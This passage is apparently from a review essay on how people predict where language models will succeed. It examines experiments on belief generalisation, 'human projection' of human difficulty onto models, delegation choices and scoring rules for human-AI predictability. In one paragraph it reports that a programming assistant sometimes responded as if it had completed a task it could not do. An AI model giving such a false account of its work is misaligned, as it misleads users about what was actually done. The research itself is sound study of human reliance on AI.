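In the earlier survey, Vafa and colleagues found that most random pairs of questions change no belief. Some of those zeros probably come from the way people fill in scales, rather than from people seeing no connection between the questions. In the later experiment, participants saw the AI answer one grammar question and then judged its chances on the next, and two thirds of the reports were still flat even though the questions were very closely related.

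The pairwise function also has no obvious way to represent a general impression of a system. Biswas and colleagues found that a belief 10 points higher at the end of one task went with a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher in the next, even though tasks such as grammar and travel planning have little in common. Some of this may only reflect people who were optimistic throughout. However, when the analysis left out people's stated beliefs, the AI's true accuracy in the previous task also predicted the next starting belief. The researchers had also varied the order of tasks by design, so people seem to have carried over some of what they saw.

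Biswas and colleagues call this a departure from rationality, because a rational person would judge the system afresh on each unrelated task. That standard is too strict, since all the answers appeared to come from one system, and someone who doesn't know how good a system is can reasonably treat its performance on grammar as weak evidence of how well it plans travel. The inference misled people in this experiment because the researchers had fixed the three success rates separately.

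*Mind the Gap!* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025) found similar carry-over with a real model and a more natural task. Bilingual writers used an AI writing assistant to produce charity advertisements in English and Spanish. Those who started in Spanish, where such models tend to be weaker, later used the assistant less in English. The study measured use, not beliefs about the assistant, so the writers may have formed a habit rather than an opinion.

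Stated beliefs appear to be connected with what people choose. In the scripted experiment, a 10-point higher belief in the AI went with about 21% higher odds of letting it answer, after adjusting for participants' confidence in themselves. This is more direct evidence for the link from belief to deployment decision than Lubars and Tan had, because these participants could hand their questions to an actual AI, or something that looked like one.

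### Averages, exam questions and known results

Vafa and colleagues took the majority answer for each test pair, so they treated a five-to-three split the same as a unanimous one. They acknowledge that the function may differ from person to person. Biswas and colleagues found that people differed widely before seeing any answers. Participants' starting belief in the AI was 8.4 percentage points higher for each additional point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. Two people who watch the same demonstration could therefore end up on opposite sides of a threshold even if they revise their beliefs in the same way.

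Exam questions are also an odd way to study how people judge a tool they might use for work. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, came closer to real work by having 577 Americans watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams of the sort people put in slides. The tool failed on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the failures were on simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference, contrary to what BERT's prediction about colour and chemistry would suggest.

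Someone who cared only about money and expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. The actual bids fell by 6 cents over that range instead of 20, which looks like the slow revision in the scripted experiment. But the comparison is loose. Participants had to write their own prompts for the new diagrams, so they may have bid low because they doubted their own ability or did not want to make the effort.

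In all three designs, people learned whether each answer was right, but the business owner often won't. She can judge a summary of a meeting she attended, but she may be unable to judge a confident answer about a contract she has never read. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) analyses real conversations in which people asked a model for something it could not do. Sometimes the model refused, and sometimes it responded as if it had done the task. The paper also explains that transcripts can't easily replace a survey, because they usually look the same whether a person left with what they wanted or gave up.

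### Experienced users and agents

Nobody appears to have repeated the survey by Vafa and colleagues since 2024. Its respondents had known chatbots for only a short time, and some of their reasoning has dated. One of them expected the model to do badly because both questions could be answered by searching online, which many chatbots now do routinely. The researchers expected the function to change as people learned more about the models, and recommended collecting the data again over time. Using the 2024 responses to rank today's models requires assuming that people still generalise in the same way.

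Evidence about experienced users is scarce. *Beyond Tools* (2025), an interview study of people who use language models heavily, describes two participants who thought of the models as average, general decision-makers. One of them considered his own social understanding below average and consulted a model on social decisions, reasoning that training on so much data should make it at least as good as an ordinary person. He based this belief on his theory of how models are built rather than on particular answers. Two interviews can't show how common this kind of reasoning is, but a survey that changes only the last answer a person saw would miss it.

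For agents, the closest evidence is about people's willingness to use them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants read responses from several AI advisors, then chose one of them, or none, for new tasks. In the same six scenarios, significantly more people declined any AI when it would act for them than when it would only advise. They may have generalised less, doubting that a good advisor would also be good at acting. Or they may have had the same belief in both cases but a higher deployment threshold, wanting more certainty before letting the AI act. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask participants what they believe as well as what they choose. They would also have to account for partial success, since an hour of work by an agent that gets nine steps out of ten right is harder to interpret than a single right or wrong answer.

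## Expecting a model to find hard what people find hard

People who see a model's answer usually have an opinion about how hard the question was, so a model that solves a difficult problem seems clever to them, and one that fails at something a child could do seems useless. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) attribute these judgements to "human projection", the habit of expecting a model to find the same things hard or confusing that people do. Human projection would explain why some answers changed beliefs much more than others in the survey by Vafa and colleagues.

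Human projection combines two assumptions. The first is that each solver has a single level of ability in a subject and that questions lie on a single scale of difficulty. Abler solvers then do better on every question, and everyone does worse on harder ones. Designers of school tests assume much the same when they turn a pupil's answers into a grade. The second assumption is that the human scale of difficulty also applies to the model:

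perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI.

The degree of projection, λ, ranges from 0, for someone who knows exactly which tasks are hard for the model, to 1, for someone who goes entirely by what is hard for people. Dreyfuss and Raux show that λ should be higher when a person has only a vague idea of what is hard for the model, because her knowledge of people is then the better guide. They therefore do not consider projection an error in itself.

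### Why the inference works for people

Suppose the business owner is hiring a bookkeeper, and half the applicants are strong at arithmetic and half are weak. Strong applicants correctly answer 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. Weak applicants correctly answer 80% and 10%. She asks an applicant one question and uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that the applicant is strong.

| What she sees | Chance the applicant is strong | Chance of getting another easy question right | Chance of getting another hard question right |
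|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 89% | 35% |
| Easy question right | 55% | 90% | 38% |
| Easy question wrong | 9% | 82% | 15% |
| Hard question right | 86% | 95% | 53% |
| Hard question wrong | 31% | 86% | 25% |

A mistake on an easy question nearly rules out a strong applicant, because strong applicants make one only 2% of the time. Success on a hard question is good evidence of strength for the same kind of reason. The other two results are less informative. (The paper prints its formal condition for failures the wrong way round. As written, failing a hard question would be the stronger sign of low ability, which contradicts the paper's own predictions.)

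Suppose she applies this table to a model that gets 82% of questions right whether they are easy or hard. If she sees it fail an easy question, she expects it to solve 15% of hard ones, but it will solve 82%. If she sees it solve a hard question, she expects it to get 95% of easy ones right, but it will get 82%. For this model, a mistake on an easy question is exactly as informative as a mistake on a hard one.

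### What people believed about ChatGPT's mathematics

ChatGPT 3.5 behaved roughly like that model in August 2023. Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT and adults on Prolific 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international mathematics test for pupils from fourth grade to the end of high school. They defined a question's difficulty as the percentage of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT got 82% right, and people got 67%. People's success rate fell from about 95% on the easiest tenth of the questions to 21% on the hardest tenth, while ChatGPT's was about 80% at every level of difficulty.

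The researchers then asked 911 people to try ten of the questions themselves and estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. Another 222 people estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person had solved each question. Accurate estimates earned a bonus. The average estimate for ChatGPT fell from around 90% on the easiest questions to 65% on the hardest. People overrated it on easy questions and underrated it on hard ones, and their estimates explained only 0.2% of the variation in whether ChatGPT was right.

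For each extra percentage point of difficulty, estimates fell by 0.32 points for ChatGPT and 0.65 for a person. The smaller drop for ChatGPT may come partly from a belief that machines are good at mathematics, since someone who expects nearly every answer to be right has little room to lower their estimates for hard questions. Among the most optimistic tenth of those judging a person, the drop was also small, at 0.35. The difference between the overall figures therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people project only about half of human difficulty onto an AI.

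Trying the questions first must have made their difficulty more vivid, which may have strengthened the effect. Calling ChatGPT's errors "unrelated to difficulty" is also slightly too strong. Its accuracy fell by an estimated 0.1 points or so per point of difficulty, with a standard error just as large, so a modest relation is possible. On the same questions, the accuracy of Google's Bard fell by 0.3 points per point of difficulty, almost exactly the slope people had wrongly expected of ChatGPT.

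In the second part of the experiment, 809 people estimated ChatGPT's chances on a hard question, saw its result on another question that was either very easy or very hard, and then revised their estimate. In the reported regression, success on a hard question raised estimates about 13 points more than success on an easy one, while failure on an easy question lowered them only about 5 points more than failure on a hard one. The results therefore give weaker support to the idea that failing an easy question does special damage to people's confidence in a model. Anthis and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between failures on simple and complex diagrams. Dreyfuss and Raux raise one possible reason, which is that people also generalise directly between similar questions. All the participants were judging a hard question, so a failure on another hard question may have seemed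 more relevant.

### Why projection leads to all or nothing

Projection affects which tasks people hand over as well as what they believe. Suppose a manager has two kinds of work, one easy for people and one hard, and knows how well her staff do each. She projects completely (λ = 1) and tries the model on the hard work only. If it beats her staff, she places it above them on a single scale of ability, expects it to do better at everything, and gives it the easy work too. If it does worse, she gives the hard work back to her staff. Either way, she doesn't keep using the model for the hard work alone, even if that would be best.

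Dreyfuss and Raux prove that partial use is never stable for such a person. A choice is stable (economists call it a Berk-Nash equilibrium) if it is the best one given her belief about the model's ability, and that belief is the best available fit to the results the choice produces. Using the model for nothing is always stable, because she then sees no results that could contradict a low opinion of it. Using it for everything is stable if she would infer from its combined results on both kinds of work that it is more able than her staff, so an excellent record on one kind can hide a poor record on the other. If the technology improves over time, the same reasoning implies that she adopts it too late and then uses it for too much.

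### Sixty rounds of delegation

To test part of this theory, Dreyfuss and Raux ran an experiment in August 2024 with two pools of mathematics problems. People solved 78% of the easy pool and 23% of the hard pool, while the AI solved 66% of each. In each of 60 rounds, half with easy problems, participants gave a problem to either a random person or the AI. They saw immediately whether their pick had solved it and earned 3 cents if so. At the end, they chose who should do ten more problems of each kind.

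| Final choice | Expected successes on 10 easy problems | Expected successes on 10 hard problems | Total out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for hard problems only | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |
| AI for everything | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| AI for nothing | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| AI for easy problems only | 6.6 | 2.3 | 8.9 |

Half the participants saw a human-like AI called Morgan, which had a logo and displayed its sample answers as if typing them. The others saw a "black box", which the instructions described without reference to a person. In the Morgan group, 34% chose the AI for everything, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The Morgan group also made the best choice less often (55% compared with 73%).

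Handing everything to the AI led to 1.2 fewer successes out of 20 than using it in the best way, and not using it at all led to 4.3 fewer. Over-use was therefore the smaller mistake, and someone who made it still got almost three quarters of what the AI could add. The final choice paid at most $2 for 20 problems, so the expected loss from over-use was about 12 cents. Averaged over everyone, the neutral presentation added roughly 0.2 successes per 20 problems.

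These percentages come from a second sample of only 117 people, and the difference in full adoption is about 20 people against 9. Raux (2024), in *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs*, had registered a plan in advance for 300 to 320 participants, predicting that the neutral presentation would reduce full adoption and increase the share of best choices. In the first sample, of 309 people, the neutral presentation reduced full adoption but did not increase the share of best choices. The researchers found signs that many participants had misjudged which pool people found harder, so they ran the experiment again with the pools labelled "grade school" and "high school". Both samples therefore support the effect on full adoption, but only the smaller one supports the effect on best choices (p = 0.046).

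It is also unclear which part of the presentation made the difference. Morgan's users knew that it was built on a language model. The neutral group chose between a person and an unexplained box, though Raux's plan allows for some of them suspecting that it was an AI. Knowing that something is a chatbot might be enough to make people compare it to a human. If so, removing the name and typing effect from a known chatbot would matter less than these results suggest. The neutral group also started with a lower opinion of the AI, although the effect on full adoption remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

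### Whether users learn

Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment also tests the objection that projection is a beginner's mistake that users will soon unlearn. Participants got immediate feedback over sixty rounds and estimated the AI's success rate at the start, halfway through and at the end.

| Average estimate of the AI's success rate | Start | Halfway | End | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like AI, easy problems | 89% | 74% | 71% | 66% |
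| Human-like AI, hard problems | 79% | 70% | 70% | 66% |
| Neutral black box, easy problems | 75% | 64% | 61% | 66% |
| Neutral black box, hard problems | 63% | 63% | 65% | 66% |

The objection is largely right about these averages. People who saw the human-like AI at first expected it to do 10 points worse on hard problems, but by the end they expected a gap of less than 1 point. Most of the change came in the first 30 rounds. Most participants in both groups also ended up using the AI only on hard problems, a partial use that the theory rules out for someone who projects completely. The theory assumes that λ never changes, but the average participant's λ seems to have fallen.

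But a third of the human-like group still handed every problem to the AI. The group's final estimates for easy problems were 71% for the AI and 72% for people, so the two looked about equal when people were really 12 points better. The group misjudged people about as much as it misjudged the AI. Some of the error may also have been bad luck. By a rough calculation, someone who tried the AI and people about 15 times each on easy problems would see the AI do at least as well more than a quarter of the time, even without projecting human difficulty onto it. Sixty rounds may be too few to learn which of two fairly similar success rates is higher, though they are enough to learn that a model's results don't follow human difficulty.

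Learning is harder in ordinary use than it was in the experiment. Participants saw problems sorted by colour, had every answer marked, and could try the AI with little to lose. The business owner would have to sort her tasks and find the model's errors herself, and if its mistakes embarrassed her in the first week, she might stop using it before she had learned much. But she might also use it for years, which would give her more time to learn, and fewer than half of the participants had ever interacted with an AI before.

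### Mistakes that no person would make

People can also expect a model's wrong answers to be as close to the question as a person's would be. A person who misunderstands a question usually answers a related one, so a wildly irrelevant answer suggests that something is badly wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux studied how people react to such answers from Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a stock of answers that staff have checked, so when it fails, it typically gives a good answer to the wrong question. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might be told where in the car to install it, or which baby food is best. Neither answer helps, but the first mistake is easier to understand.

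The researchers searched about 2,200 real conversations for pairs in which users asked the same thing and Dewey misunderstood both times. Parents then rated how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand in the same way. That left five pairs whose answers were equally useless but differed in how reasonable the mistake seemed.

In the experiment, 905 current or expecting parents each read three good answers and then two failures. One group saw the reasonable failures and the other saw the unreasonable ones. People's estimate of how often Dewey answers correctly fell by 80% more after unreasonable failures than after reasonable ones, and their trust fell by 75% more. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles, 39% of the group that saw unreasonable failures chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group. Over the next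 three weeks, 1.3% of the group that saw unreasonable failures used the chatbot (about 6 people), compared with 3.3% of the other group (about 15).

This is the most realistic of the three experiments because it records what people did with a real product, but it is less clear that they were wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that an odd mistake reveals little about Dewey's quality, since Dewey always shows the closest match by its own measure and most of its answers are very useful. But they didn't test whether systems that make stranger mistakes also make more of them, and a parent who had seen five answers couldn't know how Dewey performs overall. Dewey is also a narrow tool with prepared answers. The developer of a general-purpose model could keep more users by making its errors look more human, without serving those users any better.

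### Expecting a model to share one's preferences

Many tasks have no single correct answer, and the best answer depends on the person asking. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked participants to make choices about risk, waiting for money and sharing with others, and to play strategic games. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose in the same situations on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if their prediction was close to its average choice.

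In every situation, the average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individual predictions also leaned towards the participant's own choice, so people with different tastes expected different things from the same model. Participants projected their preferences onto other people about as strongly as onto GPT-4o, but predicted other people's choices much more accurately.

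People with more experience of generative AI didn't predict GPT-4o's choices any better, and there was no sign that they projected their own preferences much less. This is only weak evidence against the idea that users learn from experience, because few people see what a chatbot would do with someone else's money, and using one to write emails doesn't show them.

He and colleagues also show that this mistake can make a better model harmful. In their theory, the loss from a decision is the squared distance between what the AI does and what the user would have wanted. A user with average preferences who notices only half of the AI's bias therefore expects only a quarter of the loss it causes. Suppose she would lose 10 units through effort and error by deciding for herself, and 48 through the AI's bias by delegating. She expects to lose 12 by delegating, so she decides for herself and loses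 10. If an improved version reduces the loss from bias to 36, she expects to lose 9, so she delegates and loses 36. As with the second model in the earlier mathematics example, the improvement leads her to trust the AI with something it still does badly.

### Whether newer models fail where people do

How far projection misleads people depends on whether models make more errors on questions that people find harder. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues noted in *On the Perception of Difficulty* (2023) that researchers had mostly estimated difficulty for humans and for models separately, and proposed an experiment to compare them under the same conditions. In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Nature, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared several generations of GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. Models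 tended to fail more often on questions that people considered harder, but no level of difficulty was low enough for users to rely on every answer. Later models also declined fewer questions and gave more answers that were plausible but wrong.

Newer work mostly finds the same loose relation. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models with 10,000 human solvers per puzzle on the New York Times word game Spelling Bee. The rank correlation between human difficulty and the models' misses would be 1 if both followed the same order. It was 0.28 to 0.30 for four Qwen models of different sizes and 0.42 for Claude Haiku, the highest of any model tested. Human difficulty is a reasonable first guess about where these models fail, but even a correlation of 0.42 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in ranks.

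Strong models can depart further from the human pattern of difficulty. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test on Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on items that more people had solved. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 72.5% of the 43 items for which all three human judgements were wrong. Someone who expected the model to fail where people do would have done those items herself. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares 142 people with 46 models on everyday questions about causes. People got 71% right. The categories of question that were hard for people were also hard for Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small model, with a correlation of 0.89. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were more accurate, at 90% and 87%, but their answers matched the human pattern less well. At least on these questions, a user who moved to a better model would have had more right answers but been less able to predict which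 ones were wrong.

How long a model reasons may also matter. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) uses ten years of mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, along with the error rates of the whole national cohort. Giving models more computation for reasoning changed which questions they solved as well as how many, and how closely the questions' difficulty for a model matched their difficulty for people depended on how capable the model was. Some of these comparisons are between different versions of a model, so computation wasn't always the only difference. Still, the result suggests that switching on a reasoning mode could make a user's knowledge of a model's weak spots out of date, as an update can.

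Sentence comprehension is an exception to the idea that stronger models are less like people. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), larger models generally came closer to the human order of difficulty, and o4-mini reached a correlation of 0.929. But that figure comes from ranking only seven kinds of sentence, and it doesn't show which individual sentences a model will misread. The main difference was that garden-path sentences, which lead the reader towards a wrong interpretation before the end, were harder for models than for people, relative to the other kinds.

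People's disagreements, like their errors, are a poor guide to where a model will go wrong. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of automatic marking of short written answers, finds no reliable link between the questions human markers disagree on and the ones language models mark badly. Markers often disagree because the marking rules are vague, while models may make mistakes because of children's spelling. A school that let a model mark only the questions its teachers agree on would therefore have little assurance that the model would mark them well.

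Users may not get a reliable answer by asking a model which tasks are hard. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained simple programs to read a problem's difficulty from the internal activity of 60 models. On competition mathematics, the programs could recover the difficulty that people had assigned with a correlation of about 0.88, but they were much worse at recovering difficulty measured by how well language models perform. So models seem to carry more usable information about what people find hard than about what models find hard. Even the information about people may not show up in the models' answers. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), researchers asked models how hard exam questions would be for students, and the larger models tended to agree with one another and be wrong about the students.

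## Scoring a model by whether people can predict where it succeeds

An evaluator can count it against a model when people misjudge where the model will succeed. Vafa and colleagues propose a score for this, called weighted generalized accuracy. A person sees the model answer one question and forms a belief about whether it will answer another correctly. The score compares that belief with the model's actual result on the second question.

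### The score and the threshold behind it

Let y be 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let b be the person's belief, between 0 and 1, that it will be right. The score for one question is

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b).

A right answer earns more points the more the person trusted the model, and a wrong answer earns more the less she trusted it. α sets how much doubt about a wrong answer counts relative to trust in a right one. If the business owner gives the model a 70% chance of answering an email well and α is 9, a good reply scores 0.7 and a bad one scores 9 × 0.3 = 2.7.

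Each α corresponds to a deployment threshold, the probability of success a person requires before handing over a task. If the true chance of success is q, the expected score is

q·b + α(1 − q)(1 − b) = α(1 − q) + b·[q − α(1 − q)].

Full trust scores best when q is above α/(1 + α), because the part in square brackets is then positive. Below that threshold, complete distrust scores best. An α of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and values of 9, 19 and 99 give 90%, 95% and 99%. This is the same rule as in the earlier mathematics example, with α in place of c, the penalty for a wrong answer.

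*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to a model's own choice between answering and saying "I don't know". It proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for mistakes. Ideally the penalty would match the harm a mistake does, but the paper describes that as impractical because the harm depends on the application and the users. α is hard to choose for the same reason. The business owner might accept a 60% chance of success for a list of slogans but want 99% for a contract.

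Raw scores can't be compared between models. With α at 99, a model that always fails and that nobody trusts scores 99 points per question, while one that always succeeds and that everyone trusts scores 1. Vafa and colleagues divide each model's raw score by the average of y + α(1 − y), the score it would get if people knew in advance which answers were right, so that every model's final score lies between 0 and 1.

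The result is a weighted average of people's trust in the right answers and their distrust of the wrong ones. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the right answers carry 80% of the weight when α is 1 and 4% when α is 99.

### Eight models from 2024 and earlier

Vafa and colleagues drew 500 random pairs of questions and had eight models answer them. They estimated people's beliefs about these pairs with BERT, which they had trained on their survey, rather than asking people directly. In an appendix, they repeat the comparison with cross-entropy, a logarithmic measure that heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

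| Model | Score at 50% threshold (higher is better) | Score at 99% threshold (higher is better) | Cross-entropy at 50% (lower is better) | Cross-entropy at 99% (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 | 0.788 | 0.938 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.494 | 0.388 | 0.733 | 0.950 |
| StripedHyena Nous 7B | 0.495 | 0.384 | 0.733 | 0.960 |
| Mistral Instruct 7B | 0.517 | 0.384 | 0.689 | 0.960 |
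| Llama-2 13B | 0.499 | 0.386 | 0.725 | 0.956 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 | 0.701 | 0.969 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 | 0.668 | 0.965 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 | 0.588 | 0.977 |

GPT-4 ranks first at the 50% threshold and last at the 99% threshold on both measures. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence. They write in the abstract of the published paper that more capable models "can do worse on the instances people choose to use them for".

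These models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with models from 2025 or 2026. The reversal between GPT-4 and Alpaca is also small, at 1.3 points, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for either measure.

The reversal may also apply to fewer users than the paper suggests. The main results have two more columns, headed 90% and 95%, where GPT-4 scores 0.408 and 0.386. These headings are probably wrong, because no combination of accuracy and average beliefs gives GPT-4's four scores under the formula at those thresholds. Thresholds of 95% and 98% do fit, and the appendix uses those headings for cross-entropy. If they are correct, GPT-4 still leads at 95% on both measures, and the reversal affects only people who demand more than 95% certainty.

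### What the estimated beliefs looked like

The published scores also let us roughly infer the beliefs that went into them. Suppose people gave GPT-4 a 63% chance of success on every question and it got 76% right, while they gave Alpaca a 61% chance on every question and it got 34% right. With the corrected headings, these four numbers reproduce all 16 published figures for the two models to within 0.002. The estimated beliefs may have varied a little between questions, but much variation would have raised the cross-entropy above the published values.

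So the estimated beliefs were about the same whether GPT-4 got a question right or wrong. They were also about the same for GPT-4 and Alpaca, although GPT-4 was right more than twice as often. This is less surprising given that people had seen an unnamed model answer just one question, usually on an unrelated subject. Trust in GPT-4 was two points higher than in Alpaca, probably because GPT-4 had answered more of those earlier questions correctly.

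With beliefs this flat, the reversal can occur without any special failure of judgement. At the 50% threshold, most of GPT-4's weight is on right answers, so it scores well because it has many of them. At 99%, nearly all the weight is on wrong answers, and the score measures little more than how much people distrust the model. People who sensibly trust a model more after seeing it succeed will then lower the better model's score. A new sample of 500 pairs might well show the same gap, so how to interpret the gap is a bigger concern than whether it arose by chance.

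The score doesn't show that people get worse results from GPT-4. Under the paper's threshold rule, someone who thinks each model has a 63% chance of being right would give neither model any questions if they required 99% certainty. If they required 50%, they would give both models every question, and would get 76% right answers from GPT-4 and 34% from Alpaca. Even if people handed over questions in proportion to their beliefs, and lost 99 points for each wrong answer, they would lose about 14 points per question with GPT-4 and about 40 with Alpaca. The score doesn't reflect this difference because it compares people's results from each model only with the best they could have got from that model.

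The proof about dominant models already establishes the headline claim that capable models *can* do worse. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a different theoretical model, in which workers divide limited effort between projects. Workers who overrate the AI withdraw too much effort from each project, so over some range a larger AI system lowers total output. If workers underrate the AI, output still rises with its size, but more slowly. This result is also theoretical, and the paper doesn't measure how often the effect occurs.

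### Evidence from beliefs that people stated

Another appendix to the paper by Vafa and colleagues gives more direct evidence because it uses people's stated beliefs without BERT. Respondents saw answers to school chemistry and logic questions, knowing that some came from people and some from AI but not which. Whether they were confident that the next answer would be right or expected it to be wrong, they were correct more often when a person had given it. The link between confidence and success was less clear for language models. The test supports the claim that people find it harder to predict models than to predict other people, though it covered only two subjects, with 585 pairs of questions and human answers from 15 people.

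People's judgement is sometimes better than that. *SciPredict* (2026) tests whether language models can predict the results of scientific experiments. Models were more accurate on tasks that human experts rated as less difficult and more feasible to predict, while the models' own confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The experts' ratings therefore contain useful information about where models succeed, but because the experts were rating the tasks rather than the models, the result doesn't show that users would think to apply it.

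### Why honest beliefs can score badly

A scoring rule is proper if a person does best, on average, by reporting what she believes. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives the Brier score as a standard example. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If a model is right 80% of the time, always saying 80% gives an average Brier score of 0.16, and always saying 100% gives 0.20.

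Weighted generalized accuracy isn't a proper scoring rule, because an honest report doesn't always get the best expected score. With the same model and α at 1, the honest report of 80% scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while a report of 100% scores 0.80. The formula is linear in the report b, so the best report is 0 or 1 unless the true probability q is exactly at the threshold.

Vafa and colleagues didn't pay respondents according to this score, so respondents had no reason to exaggerate. The problem arises when evaluators use the score to rank models. Two models might both be right 80% of the time, but users of one correctly believe it has an 80% chance on each task, while users of the other are certain it will succeed. If people hand over any task they think the model has at least a 50% chance of getting right, both groups hand over everything and get equally good results,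 but the second model scores 12 points higher. An evaluator can avoid this by first converting each belief into the decision it implies, 1 for handing over the task and 0 for keeping it. Both models then score 0.80.

At high thresholds, the score mostly rewards distrust. With α at 99, believing that a model with an 80% success rate never succeeds scores 0.96, correctly believing that it succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.22, and trusting it completely scores 0.04. Someone who needs 99% certainty is right not to use such a model, so refusing it should score well. But people can nearly maximise the score by trusting nothing, which makes it a poor measure of whether they know where the model succeeds.

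Cross-entropy is proper when α is 1, and GPT-4 scores best on it at that setting. At higher thresholds, the extra weight on wrong answers makes it improper. When α is 99 and the true chance of success is 80%, reporting about 4% gives the best expected score. The two measures therefore both reward distrust, so their agreement at 99% isn't independent confirmation of the reversal.

Even a proper score depends partly on how often the model is right. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) therefore also uses Winkler's score, an adjusted Brier score that gives 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for someone who knows only the model's average accuracy. Someone who always gave a 63% chance of success to a model that is right 76% of the time would score below zero.

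### Measuring decisions

A score meant to reflect results in use should start from what people do. The bids that Anthis and colleagues collected for their diagram tool are one example. Each participant named the most she would pay, and the computer then drew a random price. If the price was no higher than her bid, she paid that price and used the tool. Her bid determined whether she bought, but not the price, so she had no reason to understate or overstate what she would pay.

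In the same experiment, failures on simple diagrams lowered participants' ratings of AI's expected usefulness more than failures on complex diagrams did (p = 0.036), but the bids showed no such difference. The ratings concerned AI in general, so the two results don't contradict each other. Still, an evaluator who had collected only the ratings might have concluded that failing at easy tasks drives users away.

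The value of a decision also depends on what the person would otherwise have done. Suppose the business owner has ten client emails to answer, and the model would answer six of them well. A good reply from the model earns 1 point and a bad one loses 1 point. Her own replies are always good, but each earns 0.5 points, which is 1 point minus half a point for the effort. Writing all ten herself earns 5 points. The best possible score is 8, which she gets by giving the model exactly the six emails it would answer well and writing the other four herself.

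| Emails handed over | Good and bad replies from the model | Her points | Lost by handing over the wrong number | Lost by choosing the wrong emails | Score with α = 3 | Score with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 good, 0 bad | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 5 good, 1 bad | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 6 good, 2 bad | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 6 good, 4 bad | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

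The first two rows have the same total for different reasons. The owner who hands over two emails picks only ones that the model answers well, but she hands over too few. The owner who hands over six has the right number but includes one that the model answers badly and keeps one that it would have answered well. It would help the first owner to learn that the model is better than she thinks, while the second needs to learn which kinds of email it gets wrong.

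The two columns of losses adapt a method from *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which covers people who choose between their own answer and an AI's recommendation. The method compares a person's result with a benchmark, the best result available to someone who relied on the AI equally often, and attributes the gap to relying on the AI in the wrong cases. The gap between this benchmark and the best result at any level of reliance is the loss from relying too much or too little. The method measures both losses in payoffs, so a mistake adds little to either when the two options were about equally good.

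The table is harsher than Guo and colleagues' method in one respect, because it compares the owner with someone who knows in advance which replies will be good. Their method compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has only the information available at the time. If two emails look alike and the model fails on only one, the ideal decision-maker couldn't tell them apart either, so it would be unfair to blame the owner.

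The last two columns show that the formula from Vafa and colleagues works well here if its inputs are decisions and the right α. The owner gains 0.5 points from a good model reply and loses 1.5 from a bad one, compared with writing the reply herself. That makes α 3 and the threshold 75%, and the scores follow her points exactly. An evaluator who looked only at the 1-point penalty and forgot that the owner could write the emails herself would set α to 1. An owner who earns 6 points by handing over two emails would then get the same score as one who earns 2 points by handing over all ten.

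Even with the right α, the normalised score can misrank models. Suppose a second model would answer nine of the ten emails well and the owner hands it all ten. She earns 8 points, more than anyone in the table. But the score is 9/(9 + 3) = 0.75, below the 0.78 of the first two rows, because she failed to spot the one bad reply, and trusting a bad reply lowers a good model's score a lot. Evaluators comparing models should therefore report her points next to the 5 she would earn without any model, and use the score only to diagnose how well she judges each model.

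This kind of evaluation takes more work than a benchmark because the evaluator has to run the model on the emails the owner kept and find out how well she would have handled the ones she gave to the model. Ten emails would also be far too few, since one bad reply in place of a good one would change her total by 2 points.

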